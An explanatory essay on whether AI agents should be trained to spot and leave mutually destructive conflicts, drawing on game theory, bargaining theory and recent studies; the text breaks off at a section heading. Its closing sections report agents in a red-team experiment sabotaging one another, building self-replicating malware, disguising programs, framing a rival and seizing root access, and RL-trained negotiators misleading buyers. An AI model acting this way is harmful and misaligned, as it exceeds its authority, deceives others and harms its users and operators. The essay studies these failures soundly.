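# Should AI agents be trained to recognize and leave mutually destructive conflicts?

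## What makes a conflict mutually destructive?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as calling software tools, sending messages, setting prices or editing files. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for. As principals hand over more of their negotiating, pricing and programming, their agents meet one another, and sometimes get into conflicts that leave every side worse off.

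Price wars, arms races and sabotage are the usual examples. In a price war, sellers undercut one another until none of them earns much on a sale. Pricing software can speed this up by answering a rival's cut within seconds. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, and both end up poorer with roughly the same balance of power as before. Races to develop a technology can go the same way, and *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) gives the Cold War contest to build supersonic airliners as a case. Sabotage means working to lower a rival's output instead of raising one's own. For example, two coding agents on one server could spend a night shutting down each other's programs, and neither would finish its job.

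Whether developers should train AI agents to recognize and leave mutually destructive conflicts depends partly on what these conflicts are. Most of the terms used to describe them come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Two small games

A payoff is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for one party, by that party's own standard. The best-known table of payoffs is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two arrested accomplices sit in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran the game as an experiment in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and Albert Tucker supplied the prison story. Game theorists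 call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". With A's payoff first, the usual numbers are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1. This is an equilibrium, because neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. It is also wasteful, because both would get 3 if they both cooperated. Moving to that outcome would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

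In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs can be the same four numbers with the 1 and the 0 swapped, because the worst result for both drivers is that neither swerves.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A drives on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver would rather be the one driving on. If nothing settles who yields, there is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. With these payoffs, each driver swerves one time in three, so they crash four times in nine. Each averages about 1.67, compared with 3 if both swerved.

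An agent facing an opponent who won't back down can gain by backing down alone in Chicken, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A driver whose opponent is determined to drive on gets 1 by swerving and 0 by driving on, and needs nobody's consent to swerve. A prisoner who stops defecting while the other continues drops from 1 to 0. Some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore add a third move, staying out, whose payoff lies between those for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If that payoff is 2, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either party gains by leaving. Orbell and Dawes tested this on people in 1993 and found that they earned more on average when they had the option, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But if both parties stay out, each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

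Most rivals meet more than once. In a repeated game, the same parties face the same payoff table each round, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and both parties cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Cooperating throughout gives each party an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting gives 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium for any *p*, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

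Punishment can also leave both sides worse off. Tit for Tat is a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. If two players use it and one defects by accident, they take turns retaliating from then on. Each player alternates between scoring 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 per round, when continued cooperation would have given each of them 3. If the harm also grows with each move, the exchange is a conflict spiral.

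### Who gets hurt

A mutually destructive conflict is a contest whose outcome is worse for every party than another available outcome. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* uses nearly the same test for "costly conflict" between AGIs, hypothetical AI systems with general ability at or above the human level. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses a wider definition, which covers any outcome that leaves room for a Pareto improvement (a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off), provided that the parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash. This includes cases without hostility, such as fishing crews who empty a lake. When Piatti and colleagues in 2024 had 15 language models share a lake, a pasture and the burden of industrial pollution, even the most advanced exhausted the resource in nearly half of the runs.

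A conflict is mutually destructive if a settlement would have left both sides better off, even if one side profits from the fight. Suppose one firm sues another for 100 and wins, and each pays 30 in fees. The plaintiff gains 70 and the defendant loses 130, so both would have done better with a settlement of 85. The AI Safety Book's *Conflict* explains that parties miss such deals for several reasons, including that they cannot make their promises believable or are unsure how a fight would end.

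A contest can be hard on the loser without being mutually destructive. If two builders submit sealed offers for a contract and one gets it, any other result would have left the winner worse off. Likewise, when one side gets 5 and the other 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first is exploiting the second and has no reason to want a different outcome. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* calls a setting fully competitive when the parties' interests are wholly opposed. No outcome there is better for both sides, so a mutually destructive conflict cannot arise, and an agent that "de-escalates" loses.

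A price war can look quite different when we count the customers' payoffs as well as the contestants'. *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook, describes a market where the arrival of a third firm breaks up a cartel, a group of sellers who jointly keep prices high. The firms find themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma and all earn less. The result may still be better overall, since the game leaves out the buyers, who now pay less. Suppose two sellers earn 3 each at the high price and 1 each at the low price, and their customers gain 6 when the price falls. The sellers lose 4 between them, so everyone together is 2 better off.

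The contestants' own payoffs don't show whether their restraint helps or harms outsiders. Macmillan's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter, applies the same game to fishing crews, whose restraint saves the stock for later generations, and to oil producers, whose restraint keeps up a cartel. Coordination that benefits the agents at outsiders' expense is collusion, and contestants do not reliably avoid it to protect outsiders. In the laboratory experiment *Conspiracy Against the Public*, people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in some versions of which each defection paid something into a public good. They cooperated more when their cooperation hurt the third party.

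### The dollar auction

The economist Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, gave the study of escalation its standard model. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must pay too and gets nothing. With bids in steps of five cents, a bidder who has just fallen behind faces these choices:

| Own bid against rival's (cents) | Result of quitting | Result if one more bid wins | Both bids together after that raise |
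|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 25 | −20 | +70 | 55 |
| 45 against 50 | −45 | +45 | 105 |
| 90 against 95 | −90 | 0 | 195 |
| 95 against 100 | −95 | −5 | 205 |
| 195 against 200 | −195 | −105 | 405 |

At 90 cents against 95, a bidder who quits loses 90 cents, while one who wins at a dollar loses nothing. One step later, the other bidder can quit and lose 95 cents or win at $1.05 and lose 5. In every row, raising beats quitting by 90 cents if the rival then stops. Because a raise adds only ten cents to what the bidder has already put in, for a chance at a dollar, it looks worthwhile whenever the rival is more than 10% likely to give up. This calculation is the same at 20 cents and at two dollars. Each raise therefore looks reasonable on its own, even though the two bids together exceed the value of the prize once the bidding reaches 55 cents.

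Such behaviour does not require the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of counting money already spent as a reason to spend more, although people often explain it that way. The arithmetic above compares only what the next bid costs with what it might win. The fallacy is one proposed cause of escalation of commitment, which *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of language models, describes as persistence in a failing course of action. The distinction matters for AI agents because an agent without the fallacy could still bid two dollars for one. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk-cost effect in the written answers of one language model, gpt-oss-120B. The measured effect was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions and under two percentage points in the rest.

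Theorists disagree about whether bidders who reason well would get into this position. In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, O'Neill (1986) supposed that each bidder has $2.50 to spend, and found that the first should open at 60 cents and the other should not bid. He reasoned backward from the budget. A bidder at $1.55 can jump to $2.50 for another 95 cents, and nobody can top that, so a rival with a lower bid cannot profit by challenging. A bidder at 60 cents can likewise jump to $1.55 for another 95 cents. O'Neill concluded that the auction, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, is not a trap in itself and works by exploiting some irrationality in the bidders.

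That result depends on a known spending limit, which real rivals often lack. Ødegaard and Zheng removed the limit and found a range of equilibria. In the most peaceful one, nobody tops the first five-cent bid. In others, two bidders duel, each topping the other's bid with probability 1 − 2δ/*v*, where δ is the bid step and *v* the prize. With a five-cent step and a one-dollar prize, that probability is 90%, which leaves the other bidder indifferent between raising and quitting. No equilibrium brings the auctioneer more than a dollar on average, but a single auction can bring in much more. At 90% a step, about one in seven duels that reach ten cents continues past a dollar. On this account, rational bidders can escalate because they fail to coordinate. If O'Neill is right, more capable agents should stay out of such contests on their own. If Ødegaard and Zheng are right, capability alone will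 not determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

Early evidence on how people bid in the dollar auction came largely from parties and classrooms. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), Shubik wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon" and that the game goes best when spirits are high. Bidding was less extreme in a controlled experiment by Ferraz and Houf (2026), *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*. In it, 1,395 people played 30 rounds each for a prize of 100 points, some against another person and some against an AI agent. The median pair's average closing price was 50 points, and 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize. Because the loser also pays, a closing price of 50 can mean that the two players together spent 95 points to win 100.

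The trap explains only part of this. A little over half of what the typical participant added to the price came from raising their own bid while already in the lead, when nothing forced them to. That share dipped around the 100-point mark, where Shubik's logic should apply, and bidders crossed the mark mainly by answering a rival's bid.

### Recognizing a spiral and leaving it

An agent recognizes a spiral when it sees, from inside the contest, that the contest is heading for an outcome worse for every party than another that is still available. It leaves the spiral when it ends its own part in it by conceding, agreeing to a truce, or letting a human or a rule decide the matter. De-escalation is broader and includes any move that makes the conflict less harmful or less intense, whether or not the conflict ends there. An agent can be able to recognize spirals but not leave them, or the reverse.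 A bidder who has bid 95 cents against a rival's dollar may see where the auction is going and still find that one more bid beats quitting. Ødegaard and Zheng point out that setting a stopping price in advance does not solve this, because the bidder has the same reason to continue when the bidding reaches that price. An agent that concedes every contest gets out of all its spirals without recognizing any, but it also gives up the contests it should have won.

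A simple program can combine the two. Omega Tit for Tat was one of the two top scorers in a mid-2000s rerun of a famous Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. It plays Tit for Tat while keeping a measure of deadlock, which grows as the two sides take turns defecting. When the measure passes a set threshold, the program cooperates once and resets it. As a safeguard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program switches permanently to defecting if the opponent keeps exploiting it.

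Developers change a language model's behaviour by training its weights, the numbers that turn input into output, rather than by writing rules by hand. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on examples of what they want. For an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another copy on Indian rules. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. This was miscoordination rather than conflict, because the copies had the same aim, but a modest change in the training examples was enough to produce it.

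In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a scoring rule grades the result, and training makes the actions behind high scores more likely. If an agent in a dollar auction is scored only on winning the dollar, it never has a reason to stop bidding. Scoring it on net earnings gives it one.

Ferraz and Houf trained both of their artificial bidders on records of 206 human pairs. One learned to imitate typical play. The other gave more weight to decisions from rounds that had turned out well for the player, which brought it closer to reinforcement learning. Neither agent was good at reaching the unspoken truces in which two people sometimes took turns winning at low prices. Both players finished with positive earnings in 14.9% of human pairs, but in only 5.1% of pairs that included an agent. Ferraz and Houf attribute this to the training data, in which only 28 of the 206 pairs finished with both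 players ahead, too few for either agent to learn how they did it.

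## Why do capable agents fight when a deal would be better for all?

Two bidders in a dollar auction would both gain if one bid five cents and shared the dollar. States, firms and AI agents can usually negotiate a deal like this before they fight, yet some fight anyway. Anger and miscalculated losses explain many human fights, but they give little reason to expect a capable agent that calculates its losses correctly to fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) looked for causes of war that would remain even if both sides were fully rational.

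### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both claim something worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the fighting does *c*<sub>A</sub> of damage to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If *p* is 0.6 and each side suffers 0.1 of damage, fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Those values add up to only 0.8, because fighting destroys the other 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than fighting.

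This set of splits, called the bargaining range, runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width equals the combined cost of fighting. Greater strength shifts the range but doesn't close it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9.

So a party can expect to gain from a war and still have no good reason to start one. If A holds 0.3 of the territory now, it would prefer a war worth 0.5 to the status quo. But B would rather hand over another 0.3 than fight, and A would rather accept that than fight. Fearon objected that many standard accounts of war explain why a leader might prefer war to the status quo, but not why the two sides couldn't find a settlement that both preferred to war.

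A bargaining failure occurs when parties miss a deal that all of them would have preferred to no deal. Fearon found two convincing explanations for why this happens among rational parties: they hide information from each other, or they cannot trust each other to keep the deal. He thought a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, was possible in principle but rarely the real obstacle.

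### Hidden costs and bluffs

Now suppose that fighting would lose B either 0.1 or 0.3, whoever wins, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights. The tougher B, which would lose 0.1, will let A have up to 0.7, while the weaker B, which would lose 0.3, will let A have up to 0.9.

A can demand 0.7 and be sure of peace. If it demands 0.9 instead, a weak B will accept, but a tough B will fight, and war is worth only 0.5 to A. If *q* is the probability that B is tough, the larger demand is worth 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*, or 0.9 − 0.4*q*, on average. That is more than 0.7 whenever *q* is below one half. At *q* = 0.3, A expects 0.78 from demanding 0.9, compared with 0.7 from the safe demand. If A is rational, it makes the larger demand, and three times in ten it gets a war that both sides would have avoided if A had known B was tough.

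A would learn nothing by asking B how damaging a war would be, because the weaker B would claim to be tough, just as the tougher B would. If A believed the claim, it would lower its demand. Fearon's historical case is July 1914, when Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

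A warning is more believable if it requires a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would not accept. States mobilize troops or stake their leaders' reputations for this reason. Such moves often work because they risk war, so an attempt to clear up a misunderstanding can start the fight. The side with something to prove may also have little reason to prove it this way. In the example, the tougher B gets 0.3 whether A lowers its demand to 0.7 or they go to war.

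The parties may also disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.6, B puts its own at 0.7, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1 of the prize. A then wants at least 0.5 of the prize and B at least 0.6, so no split satisfies both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it could not share this without giving away its plans, and Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from private information or faulty reasoning. AI agents could disagree for both reasons.

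### When nobody knows whether a deal exists

Better rules can prevent some of these failures. In the example with two possible costs, a rule that fixed A's share at 0.6 would suit A and either kind of B, without anyone needing to learn B's cost. Such a rule is possible because everyone knows that some deal beats war. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a harder situation, in which the parties don't know whether a worthwhile deal exists.

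A seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within a known range, and the ranges overlap. Both parties care only about their average gain. The theorem rules out any bargaining procedure that meets all four of these conditions:

- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.
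- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value.
- Each party's behaviour is in its own interest, given how the other behaves.
- No outsider pays a subsidy.

The proof covers every possible procedure, including ones with many rounds of talk, because a coordinator who collects honest reports can reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any bargaining game. The coordinator must leave each party enough of the gains that it has no reason to exaggerate, and those amounts add up to more than the trade produces.

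When a buyer's and a seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best possible procedure completes a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. One such procedure is a simple game in which both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade that would have helped both. Almost 44% of worthwhile trades are missed this way, but they are the less valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the possible gains. Making every worthwhile trade happen would take an average subsidy of one sixth per pair, which is as much as the average pair would gain from trading.

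A fixed price can produce every worthwhile trade when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. For example, a price of 2 does so if the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3. A price between the two ranges also works if they don't overlap. Even when the theorem applies, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a suitable fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

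### Promises that will not hold

Two parties who hide nothing from each other can still fight if one of them cannot credibly promise to keep a deal that would be better for both. This is called a commitment problem, and changes in the parties' strength often cause it.

Suppose A and B must divide a prize every year, and a war would permanently decide who gets it but destroy a fifth of each year's prize. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now and will be 0.9 from next year on. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the prize a year. If it waits, A will be able to get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves B at most 0.28. If B cares enough about later years, it attacks now. Both would be better off than if they fought if A kept a promise to take only 0.6 a year forever, but A will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger.

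If A's chance rose only to 0.8, B could still expect 0.36 a year after the change, and there would be no war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) derived a general condition from cases like this. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what there is to divide minus what the parties could secure by fighting. With a fifth of the prize at risk and patient parties, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points in A's chance. An AI agent's strength could change that quickly if, for example, its developer released a much better version.

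A first-strike advantage causes a similar problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. A will hold back only if it gets at least 0.65, and B will hold back only if A gets at most 0.55, so no split satisfies both. The usual remedy of punishing a betrayal in the next round fails because the victim may not survive to do it. Two coding agents that can each shut down the other's program are in much the same position. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone start many wars between states, and thinks they mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of workable deals.

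Powell argues that prizes that can't be divided raise the same difficulty. If A and B want a holy site that neither will share, they can draw lots, with a 0.6 chance of A winning. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both do better than they would from war, which is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing and can still expect 0.3 from war. The loser therefore won't honour the result unless somebody enforces it. On a shared server, the operating system could draw lots for the only graphics processor and lock out the loser.

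Scholars disagree about how much conflict each explanation accounts for. Powell points out that the two sides in a long civil war usually know each other's strength after a few years, so hidden information cannot easily explain why they keep fighting. He also notes that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned more about his aims. But Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, observes that long wars often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain if the parties cannot trust any settlement. Weak enforcement does not always ruin a deal, either. In Meirowitz and Ramsay's (2013) model, a party that could withdraw an offer after the other had accepted it did not demand more, and it could be best off keeping its word.

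### Four causes of conflict between AI agents

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) extends this theory to advanced AI systems. It keeps Fearon's two main causes and adds two more.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Informational problem | A party hides its strength or its willingness to fight, and the other takes a gamble | Proof of the hidden facts |
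| Inability to commit | A party cannot make its promise believable | A promise that binds |
| Miscoordination | Each party expects the other to yield, or binds itself to a demand that the other cannot meet | A shared way to choose among possible deals |
| Conflict-prone preferences | A party values harm to the other, or would rather punish than settle | Different preferences |

Fearon left out miscoordination because he assumed that parties who can reach a good equilibrium will do so. Clifton drops that assumption. Two drivers in a game of Chicken may both drive on because each thinks the other will probably swerve, and both may be reasoning well from what they know.

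The most worrying form of this is incompatible commitments, in which each side binds itself to a demand before it knows the other's, and the demands cannot all be met. In the original example, A might commit to accepting no less than 0.65 and B to no less than 0.45. Either commitment alone would have led to peace, because both demands lie within the bargaining range. Together they add up to 1.1, so the parties fight.

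Both sides have a reason to make such commitments early. If A commits to demanding 0.69 and B finds out in time, B's best reply is to accept 0.31. B has the same incentive, so each may rush to commit before learning much about the other. Researchers call this the commitment races problem. If both sides try to commit, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, they clash with probability *q*², so more reliable commitments make a clash more likely.

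Conflict-prone preferences narrow the bargaining range, which ran from 0.5 to 0.7 in the original example. If each side counted half of the other's loss as its own gain, the range would shrink to roughly 0.57 to 0.63. If each counted all of it, only 0.6 would remain, and both sides would be indifferent between that split and war. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely, along with agents that would rather punish forever than accept a compromise. Milder versions are more plausible, and they make all the other causes more dangerous.

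Clifton believes that when agents maximize their expected payoff, every conflict that is wasteful by their own standards results from hidden information, inability to commit or miscoordination, apart from a few implausible cases. In one of these, an agent refuses to cooperate because it fears that somebody will punish cooperators. An earlier list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group behind this work, also includes noisy observation, in which an agent punishes a hostile act that never happened.

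### Would more capable agents avoid these fights?

AI agents may eventually be able to prove things about themselves that people cannot. Clifton suggests that an agent could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it until the counterpart understood the first agent's commitments. Two agents could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. If an agent feared that inspection would expose a weakness, copies of both agents could examine each other and send back only the facts the bargain required.

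Agents could also make disclosure conditional. One might reveal its chance of winning a war, and the secret technology behind it, only if the other had committed to settle by a lottery at those odds and not to exploit the secret. Agents that can disclose and commit like this always have an efficient outcome available. In some situations, being able to prove their strength is enough, without these commitments. The strongest agents reveal their strength because weaker opponents will then give in. The next strongest then reveal theirs so that nobody takes them for weak, and so on.

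Clifton gives three reasons why agents may not become transparent to one another in time to prevent destructive conflicts. Becoming transparent could take a lot of time and resources, so an agent that did it might fall behind its rivals. Early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another. And it might be impossible to establish whether a very complex system is willing to fight without running simulations that require a lot of computation. The first two reasons depend on the order in which abilities arrive, so they would matter less if inspection became easy early on.

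Incompatible commitments are harder to get rid of, because openness doesn't help an agent that has to commit before the other side does. Conditional commitments can reduce the problem. An agent might commit to a demand but add that, if the two sides' demands clash, they will move to a second bargaining procedure, and to a third if that fails. Safe Pareto improvements, a related safeguard, change how a clash plays out so that no principal ends up worse off. Both work only if the other side has adopted a compatible approach.

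Stronger commitment can also make threats more common. Suppose a threatener demands 0.2 and says it will otherwise do 0.4 of damage, losing 0.3 itself. If its targets think there is a 40% chance that it is bound to follow through, they expect to lose 0.16 by refusing, which is less than the demand, so they refuse. The threatener has nothing to gain, so it makes no threat. At 80%, they expect to lose 0.32 by refusing, so most give in. Even if one target in five has committed never to give in, the threatener still gains on average, but it carries out the threat in 16% of cases, whereas weaker commitment led to no damage. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI might even change its own goals to become better at bargaining, and they list both promises and threats among the benefits.

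The evidence that this would increase losses overall is thin. Clifton cites unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the effect depends on how many targets hold out. Other models point the opposite way. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, parties declare they will reject any offer below some threshold, and each declaration has a fixed probability of binding them. When everyone must agree to a deal, a wasteful equilibrium always exists, however often commitments bind. An efficient equilibrium also exists, but only if commitments bind often enough and there are few parties. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient.

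### Language models as bargainers

Current language models show little sign of failing at easy bargains. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer agent and a seller agent haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and named a price at the same time. They traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, and both got nothing if they never agreed.

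Each agent had a private limit, and the buyer's was always higher than the seller's, so a deal could always benefit both. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. The researchers varied whether both agents, one or neither knew the other's exact limit. An agent that didn't know it still knew the range. Each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, played against a copy of itself.

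The agents closed between 97.5% and 100% of deals, depending on the model and on what each side knew. About 11 of 1,600 negotiations failed. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which would allow only a much lower success rate in its own setting, doesn't apply here because the two price ranges never overlap. Agents could have closed every rice deal by naming $2.10. The setup also had no weapons, threats or broken promises, so it tests only an easy version of one of the four causes of conflict.

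Misleading messages were still common. Another language model graded the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. Agents that knew their opponent's limit, but whose own limit was hidden from the opponent, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller stated a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. Yet the informed agents did worse on price than their uninformed opponents, the opposite of what standard theory predicts.

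The opening offers help explain this. Uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds or more of negotiations. Informed agents, which knew a deal was available, made milder opening demands, conceded more, and tended to accept the deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agent's ignorance to a commitment to a tough position.

The results changed when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for its own share of the gains, with nothing for a failed deal. When they trained only the seller, it got much higher prices, but the share of successful deals dropped by 13 percentage points with one training algorithm and by 28 with another. The sellers' honesty scores also fell, by 0.44 and 0.72 points. With the second algorithm, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the typical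 buyer lost money by agreeing.

These sellers behaved much like A when it demands 0.9. They accepted more failures in return for better terms, and on average they gained from it. Their messages seem to have helped many deals succeed. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the prices, the most aggressive seller's success rate fell from 63% to 2.5% in negotiations where the buyer knew both limits. Misleading talk therefore did not cause most of the failures, and may have prevented some by getting buyers to accept bad prices. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, the share of possible gains that the two agents realized also fell, in one condition from 90% to 83%.

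### Which causes training can reach

Training affects an agent's preferences most directly. Clifton warns that if developers select agents for doing better than their opponents, rather than for doing well, an agent can gain by hurting itself a little and its opponent more. Developers can avoid scoring agents that way. They can also teach an agent to be slow to make binding demands, to add a fallback in case demands clash, or to accept more than one standard of fairness, as norm-adaptive policies do. But an agent with these habits can still meet an opponent that has already committed to demanding too much.

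Hidden information is harder for one side to deal with alone, because training an agent to be honest prevents fights only if the other side has reason to trust the training. Suppose a developer trains B always to state its true cost of fighting. If A believes B, there is no war, but a B with a cost of 0.3 gets 0.1, when a bluff might have brought it 0.3. If A can't verify the training, it will treat B's honest statement as another bluff, and the risk of war remains.

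Training agents cannot create a court, stop a rival from growing stronger or remove the advantage of striking first. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem also still applies after training, as long as the agents pursue their own side's interest. These problems require outside enforcement, such as a server that blocks one agent from shutting down another's programs, or a third party willing to subsidize a deal.

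Training could stop A from gambling on a demand of 0.9, but A's principal would be worse off. With a 30% chance of facing the tougher B, an A trained to demand 0.7 gets 0.08 less on average than one that demands 0.9, while B gets 0.14 more. Together the two sides gain 0.06, but a principal who cares only about its own share would prefer the agent that sometimes ends up in a war.

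## What do AI agents do when their instructions clash?

Agents can end up fighting without ever bargaining. If three people give their agents incompatible instructions, each agent may treat the others as obstacles before it knows what they are trying to do. Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, set up such a clash on purpose. Its Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for risks, reported what happened in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026).

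### Three agents and one server

In each run, the researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran a backend, the part of an online service that users don't see, written in Python. The researchers told each agent to migrate this backend to another programming language, and gave each a different target language. In their notes, the agents mention Rust, Go and TypeScript. At the start, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, the later Opus 4.8, and two from Anthropic's more powerful Mythos line, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

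As long as the machine ran a single backend, at most one agent could finish its job. The backend could not be divided, like the holy site in Powell's argument. Fighting to a standstill left all three users without a stable service. Drawing lots would have given each user a one-in-three chance of getting what they had asked for.

The agents could also seriously harm one another. One Mythos Preview agent noted in its reasoning that it had root access (full control of a machine) and could use it to keep the other two out. Whoever did that first would win, at least for a while, so each agent had some reason to strike before the others.

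### From interference to sabotage

An agent that has just installed a Rust backend can easily mistake a colleague installing a Go backend for a saboteur, because either would remove the Rust version. Agents running every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose. They retaliated against sabotage that had not happened, and the retaliation gave the other agents good evidence of hostility.

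From then on, agents protected their own work and attacked everyone else's. They disabled one another's accounts and left behind programs that automatically kept shutting down a rival's software. The sabotage became more aggressive, and Anthropic describes some of it as self-replicating malware. To hide what they were doing, some agents disguised their programs as harmless system tools, and some planted harmful code that appeared to belong to another agent. Because three parties shared the server, the planted code could lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong one.

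Some agents considered the harm before acting. The Mythos Preview agent with root access called a lockout "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", which suggests it thought its rivals might be people. It weighed this harm against the prospect of an endless war that would make the server unusable. A bidder in the dollar auction justifies the next raise in much the same way.

### Four ways a run could end

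Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups:

- A run ended by force if an agent settled it by taking away the others' access.
- It ended in passivity if all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- It ended in a truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution, whether by standing down or in some other way.
- The rest were not settled.

The same agent can end up in control of the server whether it shuts the others out or they back down, like a driver who swerves in a game of Chicken.

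Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled their fights within two hours.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce with the other two. The figure also doesn't show how often a user got a working backend, because three agents that stopped work and waited would count as a truce too.

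The reversals are hard to explain as bargaining, because an agent that has locked out its rivals has nothing to gain for its own task by letting them back in. Perhaps it came to think that the lockout was wrong, or that its user would think so. The reversals are encouraging because an agent that cared only about its own task would not have made them. But even a lockout that is reversed within an hour keeps two other agents from working until then.

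### What the agents did to stop

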